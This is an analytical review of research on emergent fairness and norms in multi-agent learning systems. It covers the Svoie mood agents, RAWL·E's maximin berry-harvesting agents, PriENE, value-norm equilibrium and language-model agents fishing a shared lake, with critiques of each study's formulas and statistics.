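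Under plain sanctions, 169 agents died, twice as many as with no sanctions. Tzeng and colleagues explain that some agents learned to queue sooner than others, and that the slower learners took advantage of them. A norm can therefore be most dangerous while only part of the society follows it. The wait in that society was short, but over 40% of the agents were dead, which presumably shortened the queue.

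It is hard to tell how much of Noe's success is due to emotions. Its agents also estimate the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm, which the agents with plain sanctions do not, and Tzeng and colleagues attribute many of the deaths to this lack of foresight. Testing a society with foresight but no emotions would have separated the two effects. Tzeng and colleagues also assume that every agent shows its true feelings and reads others' feelings correctly, though they acknowledge that people can use emotions to deceive.

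### A trading game with moods

In Noe, emotions are reactions to what others do. In Svoie they are moods that temporarily replace an agent's orientation. Svoie's agents play Colored Trails, a game that researchers designed for studying negotiation. Two agents start at random places on a 4 × 4 board of coloured tiles, with one goal tile for both. Each has four random chips and can move to a neighbouring tile by spending a chip of that tile's colour. Before they move, one agent proposes a swap of chips and the other accepts or refuses. They then play a second round with the roles reversed. The score for a round is

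$$S = n + 1.5\,u\,(1+g)$$

where *n* is the number of chips left over, *u* the number used, and *g* is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if not. An agent that reaches the goal with three chips and keeps one scores 1 + 1.5 × 3 × 2 = 10. If it uses two chips, falls short and keeps two, it scores 5.

A selfish agent proposes the swap that gives it the highest score, an altruist the swap that is best for its partner, and a prosocial agent (the authors' word is "cooperative") the swap with the highest combined score. Each accepts an offer only if, by the same standard, it is better than not trading. Extra chips always help, so a selfish agent asks for all of its partner's chips in return for nothing, and another selfish agent refuses. An altruist offers all its own chips, and another altruist refuses because the swap would hurt the giver. When an altruist meets a selfish agent, though, they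 agree every time, and the altruist is left with no chips.

The scores reported by Collins and colleagues fit this account. With fixed orientations, altruists averaged 13.88 in a society that was half altruistic and half prosocial, and 9.27 in one split equally among all three orientations. Since partners are random, altruists must have averaged about 0.05 against selfish agents (3 × 9.27 − 2 × 13.88). The same arithmetic gives about 16 against other altruists.

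Svoie's mood variable makes this kind of exploitation less one-sided. Mood ranges from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. It starts at 0, rises one step when the agent reaches the goal and falls one step when it does not. At 0 the agent follows its own orientation. At 0.5 it has a 50% chance of acting fairly instead, and at 1 it always acts fairly. At −0.5 it has a 50% chance of acting spitefully, which means seeking the largest possible lead over its partner, and at −1 it always does so.

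The spiteful mood comes from research on "wounded pride". In experiments that Collins and colleagues cite, people who spitefully rejected a small offer were more likely to act spitefully towards new partners later. The fair mood is the authors' own idealised counterpart. Neither mood is aimed at whoever caused it, since the next partner is random, so an altruist that has lost its chips may act spitefully towards an agent that had no part in the loss.

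Collins and colleagues ran societies of 300 agents for 1,000 steps, three times each. These are the results for equal numbers of altruistic, prosocial and selfish agents:

| | Fixed orientations | With moods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all agents | 15.86 | 15.66 |
| Altruistic agents | 9.27 | 14.02 |
| Prosocial agents | 16.53 | 15.73 |
| Selfish agents | 21.79 | 17.24 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.324 | 0.085 |

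The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' scores divided by their mean, fell by 74%, so the scores became more equal. Selfish agents still did best and altruists worst, but the gap between them shrank from 12.5 points to 3.2.

Collins and colleagues had also predicted that moods would raise the average score, but this prediction failed. The average did not change significantly in the three-way society or in the one made up of altruists and selfish agents. In the other two societies, which paired prosocial agents with either altruists or selfish agents, the average fell by about 3%, a small but statistically significant drop.

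### How much of the equality is built in?

All agents have the same fair and spiteful policies, whatever their orientation, so they behave more alike the more often they act on their moods. An agent that reaches the goal in a random half of its rounds would spend a fifth of its time at each of the five mood values and follow its own orientation only 40% of the time. If it succeeded more or less often, that share would be even lower. Altruists and selfish agents would therefore score more alike even if their moods had nothing to do with success.

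Collins and colleagues give a more interesting explanation, in which exploited altruists start to defend themselves and successful selfish agents become more generous. This probably happens too, but their experiment cannot show how much it contributes because it lacks a control society whose agents switch to the same two policies at random.

The 74% fall in the coefficient of variation is a much better guide to the size of the change in inequality than the effect sizes, which range from 32 to 84. Each effect size measures the change against the variation between runs. There were only three runs of each society, and they hardly differ because each has 300 agents playing 1,000 steps, so the large values show that the simulation is repeatable.

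The formulas for the two moods are another problem. Let *D* be the difference between the two agents' scores after a swap. According to the paper, an agent in a fair mood proposes the swap that minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+|D|}$$

and one in a spiteful mood the swap that maximises it. But this fraction is 1 when the scores are equal and 0.2 when they differ by 4, so minimising it produces the most unequal swap. The two rules appear to be the wrong way round, in the published version as well as the preprint. Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, again describes failing agents as seeking an advantage and successful ones as averse to inequity, so this is probably a slip in the write-up, like the sign in Cha's guilt formula. The results alone can't confirm that, because shared policies would narrow the gap in either case.

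The rules for accepting a swap are also odd. An agent in a fair mood accepts only if its partner would gain more than it would, and an agent in a spiteful mood accepts only if it would gain more than its partner. Agents in either mood would therefore refuse a swap that gave both sides 5 extra points. Such refusals may help explain why moods did not raise the average score. An agent in a fair mood will also accept a selfish partner's demand for all its chips. "Generous" would be a better name for this mood, at least when the agent is responding to an offer.

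An agent's mood depends only on its own recent success, so it is at best a crude guide to who is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues' agents track this directly with a "standing ledger" of how much each agent seems to have earned over many episodes. An agent that has been ahead gives less weight to its own further gains. In Escape Room, the ledger led agents to share the burden of pulling the lever, which had previously always fallen on the same agents.

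Collins has since worked on agents that help more selectively. In a foraging game where agents need food to survive, they penalise themselves if they could have helped another agent without losing or risking much and did not. They learned to cooperate with less training than ordinary learners, although Collins cautions that the result needs further testing. Such an agent would have no reason to give a selfish partner all its chips, but the designer still has to write rules for each environment that specify when an agent should help.

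## Agents that favour the worst-off: berry harvesting and the work that followed (RAWL·E, 2025)

Fleur's agents act on preferences about masks and about other agents' payoffs. Woodgate and colleagues name Fleur among the systems that derive an *ought* from an *is*. They object to basing an *ought* on agents' preferences or on the habits agents observe, since either may be unethical. They prefer to start from a principle that philosophers have argued for, and they choose Rawls's maximin, which puts the worst-off member first.

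### Does maximin escape the objection?

It does in part. A RAWL·E agent favours the worst-off even if every agent around it is selfish, so their bad behaviour cannot lower its standard. But somebody still had to choose maximin. Woodgate and colleagues introduce it as "a widely respected fairness principle", and how widely a principle is respected depends on what people happen to think. Rawls's arguments could justify the choice, but philosophers dispute them.

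Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about ethics and that a principle can have unintuitive results. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) adds that because rational people can disagree about what is right, an AI system with one moral doctrine built in may impose it on people who reject it.

The contrast with Fleur is also less sharp than the objection suggests. Fleur's 45° angle gives equal weight to an agent's own payoff and to others'. This is close to utilitarianism, the principle of maximising total well-being, which philosophers have also defended with reasons. So maximin protects agents from copying a society's bad habits, but the designer still needs an argument for choosing it over other principles, and simulations cannot provide that argument.

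### Three modules

Four agents live on a grid with 12 berries. At each step an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Its health falls a little every step, and the agent dies if its health reaches zero. In the "allotment" version each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. In the "capabilities" version, short agents can pick only berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees.

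An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on what it has:

$$\text{well-being} = \frac{\text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{berries carried}}{0.01}$$

Eating a berry adds 0.1 to an agent's health and each step reduces it by 0.01, so a berry gives an agent ten more steps of life. Eating it leaves the agent's well-being unchanged, because the agent gains in health what it loses from its bag. Throwing it to another agent gives that agent the ten steps instead.

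Each agent has three modules:

1. The interaction module chooses the action. A neural network estimates the value of each action from the agent's own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent.
2. The ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the action. It then issues a self-directed sanction of +0.4, 0 or −0.4, which the interaction module adds to the reward before learning from it.
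3. The norms module records what the agent does as if-then rules, such as "if health is high, berries are medium and a neighbour's well-being is low, throw". It scores each rule by how often the agent uses it and how much reward it brings, and discards the weakest.

In a society of four agents, all must share a rule for it to meet the 90% threshold for a norm, since three would be only 75%.

In the full version of the paper, Woodgate and colleagues compare the positive sanction to happiness from helping and the negative sanction to guilt. Cha's guilt rule compares a driver's cost with that of the car it is holding up, whereas a RAWL·E agent considers only whoever is worst off. The RAWL·E agent's sanctions also include a bonus for helping, as well as a penalty.

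In the published algorithms, the norms do not influence what the agents do. The list of norms is not an input to the network that chooses actions, and agents do not sanction each other for breaking norms. RAWL·E's norms are therefore a record of habits that all the agents have learned, which is weaker than a shared expectation.

### How 0.4 points reverse a choice

An agent with one berry can eat it or throw it to the worst-off agent. A baseline agent, which has no ethics module, gets 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, plus the sanction.

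The paper defines the negative sanction in two ways. In the description of the rewards, an agent receives it for missing a chance to help the worst-off. In the formula and the algorithm, it applies only if the lowest well-being falls. The table compares the two definitions, assuming that eating leaves the lowest well-being unchanged.

| | Baseline | RAWL·E, penalty for a missed chance | RAWL·E, penalty for a fall |
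|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Throw it to the worst-off | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The RAWL·E agent does better by throwing under either definition, but the margin is 0.5 under the first and only 0.1 under the second. The second definition could also penalise an agent for a decline in health that it could not prevent, because health falls at every step.

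Woodgate and colleagues lowered the reward for eating from 1.0 to 0.8 so that RAWL·E agents would not win just by collecting more reward. But the cut also makes throwing more attractive relative to eating. Under the second definition, throwing is the better choice only because of the cut. A baseline with the same lower rewards and no sanction would have shown how much of the effect comes from maximin.

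Either way, the agents are generous because of the reward values the designer chose. Reward shaping is meant to work this way, so the interesting result is what happens to the society once its agents have a reason to throw berries to each other.

### What happened to the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each society. These are the averages for the allotment version:

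| | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

(The paper's text gives the baseline's total well-being as 20.60, which is really the RAWL·E society's total of berries eaten.)

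Under RAWL·E, inequality was half that of the baseline and the worst-off agent's well-being was 51% higher. The other three agents also did better, averaging 16.3 compared with 14.8 in the baseline (calculated by subtracting the lowest figure from the total). Throwing a berry to another agent only transfers well-being, so the higher total must come from gathering more berries. Perhaps this is because a new berry grows only when an agent eats one, so berries that well-fed agents keep in their bags don't add to the supply.

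The gain in survival was under one step. The increases in the total berries eaten and in the fewest eaten by any agent were not statistically significant. Since well-being includes uneaten berries, some of the worst-off agent's gain may be food it had received but not yet eaten.

The significance tests are puzzling. The difference in the fewest berries eaten has an effect size of 0.27 and is not significant, while the difference in survival has an effect size of only 0.11 and is significant. With 2,000 episodes per society, both should easily be significant. Woodgate and colleagues probably averaged across episodes before comparing the 50 steps, as their graphs do, which would leave 50 values for each society. Averaging would also explain the very large effect size of 3.09 for the lowest well-being, because it removes the variation between episodes.

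The printed settings also conflict with the reported results. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 a step still has at least 4.5 after 50 steps, so no agent could die and well-being could never fall below 450. Yet agents did die, and the reported averages are far lower. Either the actual settings were different or the paper reports well-being on another scale, and the released code could show which. The comparison may still hold if both societies ran under the same conditions.

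In the capabilities version the effects were smaller. The lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69 and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.12 to 0.07, but total well-being did not rise significantly. Woodgate and colleagues suggest that the agents got in one another's way on the smaller grid.

Throwing norms also emerged in the baseline societies, unsurprisingly, since throwing earns 0.5 there. RAWL·E agents used their throwing norms about 60% more often in the allotment version, and their norms were more general. One norm from the capabilities version was "if health is high, throw", with no condition about who needs the berry.

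Woodgate and colleagues recommend that designers use shaped rewards when nobody can list every situation in advance. They also warn that a single reward scale lets an agent trade ethical gains against other gains. In their setup, eating one berry earns as much reward as improving the position of the worst-off twice. They therefore propose combining shaped rewards with explicit measures to prevent unethical outcomes, and using several principles instead of one.

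### Combining several principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, tried the last of these ideas. Their PriENE agents pursue their own reward and also receive sanctions based on three principles: utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism, which favours equal shares. Each sanction is positive if the action improved matters by that principle's standard and negative if it made them worse. The agent adds the average of the three sanctions to its reward.

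If each sanction counts as +1, 0 or −1, a rich agent that throws a berry to the poorest gets 0 for the total, +1 for the minimum and +1 for equality, an average of 0.67. Averaging can also reward an action that harms the poorest agent. Suppose an action changes the well-being of four agents from 2, 8, 8 and 22 to 1, 13, 13 and 17. The total rises and the agents end up closer to their average, so two sanctions are +1. The minimum falls, so the third is −1, and the agent that acted still receives +0.33. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative that would prevent this, in which a negative sanction under any principle makes the combined sanction negative.

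They tested PriENE in a third berry world, where each agent can collect only one colour of berry and some colours are more plentiful. They compared it with societies that follow a single principle, over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Society | Gini coefficient | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
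| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE outperformed each principle on the measure that principle aims to improve, with less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian one. However, the egalitarian society had the highest minimum and the maximin society the highest total. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report no measure of variation, so PriENE's lead of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient may well be due to chance.

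Agents that cared only about the worst-off barely helped them, at least as measured in berries, which is an awkward result for RAWL·E. The minimum was 2.09 in the maximin society and 2.06 in the egoist one, although the maximin society gathered 15% more in total. One possible reason is that a maximin agent gets credit only for helping whoever is worst off, while an egalitarian agent can also get credit for helping others who are below average. Maximin's success in the allotment version therefore may not generalise even to other berry worlds.

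Woodgate and Ajmeri conclude that agents should weigh several principles, and that the best way to combine them may depend on the setting. They also want agents to infer others' well-being from what they can observe locally. PriENE and RAWL·E instead give agents this information directly, as Cha does with waiting costs.

### A duty to give cheap help

In 2024, Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri described foraging agents that penalise themselves for withholding help they could have given at little loss to themselves, an idea they called "implicit responsibility". RAWL·E's penalty for a missed chance to help is similar, but it appears to apply whether the agent failed to throw a spare berry or its last one.

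According to Collins, the researchers designed some versions of the game so that each agent does better by sharing food strategically than by being purely selfish or purely altruistic. The penalty mainly helps agents find a strategy that is already in their interest, so it is less clear that it would sustain help that never benefits the helper.

Collins suggests to designers that agents may be able to learn when to help without explicit commitments or rewards from others. To replace the hand-written rules that define when help takes little from the helper, Collins is exploring "empowerment", a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next. An agent could then recognise, without any rule about berries, that giving one to a starving neighbour would greatly widen the neighbour's options while hardly narrowing its own.

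### Keeping norms and values in balance

RAWL·E and PriENE fix their principles in advance. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which both the norms and the members' values change. Each member is a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts for it. The system is in "value-norm equilibrium" when its norms and its members' values agree, so that a member can follow both. A vaccination rule that stays in force after the pandemic has ended is one example of misalignment.

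To restore the balance, they propose that an organisation revise its norms or that its members reflect on their values and perhaps rank them differently. Changing only the norms leaves the organisation following every passing preference, while changing only the values leaves outdated norms in place.

The paper is a research agenda with no experiment. Its lesson for designers is to measure more than compliance, because people may obey a norm out of conviction or fear. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberately break a norm in low-risk cases and explain why, which would give the organisation evidence that the norm needs revision. They also suggest that an agent consult its owner, when necessary, before re-ranking values.

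A society's values and norms can agree perfectly when every member approves of an unfair norm, which is the problem RAWL·E was supposed to solve. Ajmeri and colleagues ask for fair procedures when norms change and for measures that account for minority values, but these are separate requirements that don't follow from equilibrium. A principle such as maximin could serve as an outside check, though its critics would ask who chose it.

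### Do the lessons carry over to language models?

RAWL·E's agents learn everything from scratch, whereas many current AI agents run on language models, which bring habits from their training and take instructions in words. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built societies of such agents that fish a lake whose stock grows back. In each round, the agents choose how hard to fish, eat a fixed amount and may punish one another at a loss to themselves. They also hear how some of the others fared, and they vote on a norm written in ordinary language. Nobody tells them how their actions translate into payoffs. A society fails when the stock collapses or an agent starves, and the researchers capped every run at 50 rounds.

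Each agent began with a one-sentence belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for selfish agents. When fish grew back quickly, these beliefs made little difference. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists accounted for 2%. Some altruistic societies that ran on smaller models starved because they fished too little.

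When fish grew back slowly, altruistic societies lasted longer with three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), while societies running on smaller models tended to collapse early whatever their starting beliefs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a developer's choice of model partly determines which norms emerge, and they call for transparent evaluation and safeguards.

This is a weak test of RAWL·E's main lesson, because an opening sentence is much less forceful than a sanction at every step, and the agents were free to revise their beliefs. Gupta and colleagues did not train the models, so their results don't show whether a maximin reward during training would make a language model more considerate. The models are also old by late 2026, since a first version of the study appeared in October 2025. Larger and smaller models behaved differently in the study, which is a reason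 to expect newer ones to differ too.

Norms mattered more than opening beliefs. In further tests on three models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about others' results, or both. Societies with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for those with only the information and 16.2 for those with neither. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds for societies with both. Selfish societies with only the vote lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds, perhaps because their members could not copy whoever had just caught the most. GPT-4o's societies lasted only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone.

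In these societies, every agent reads the winning norm before it fishes again. RAWL·E's agents compile a list of norms but never consult it, so an obvious next experiment would be to let them see it when they choose an action.
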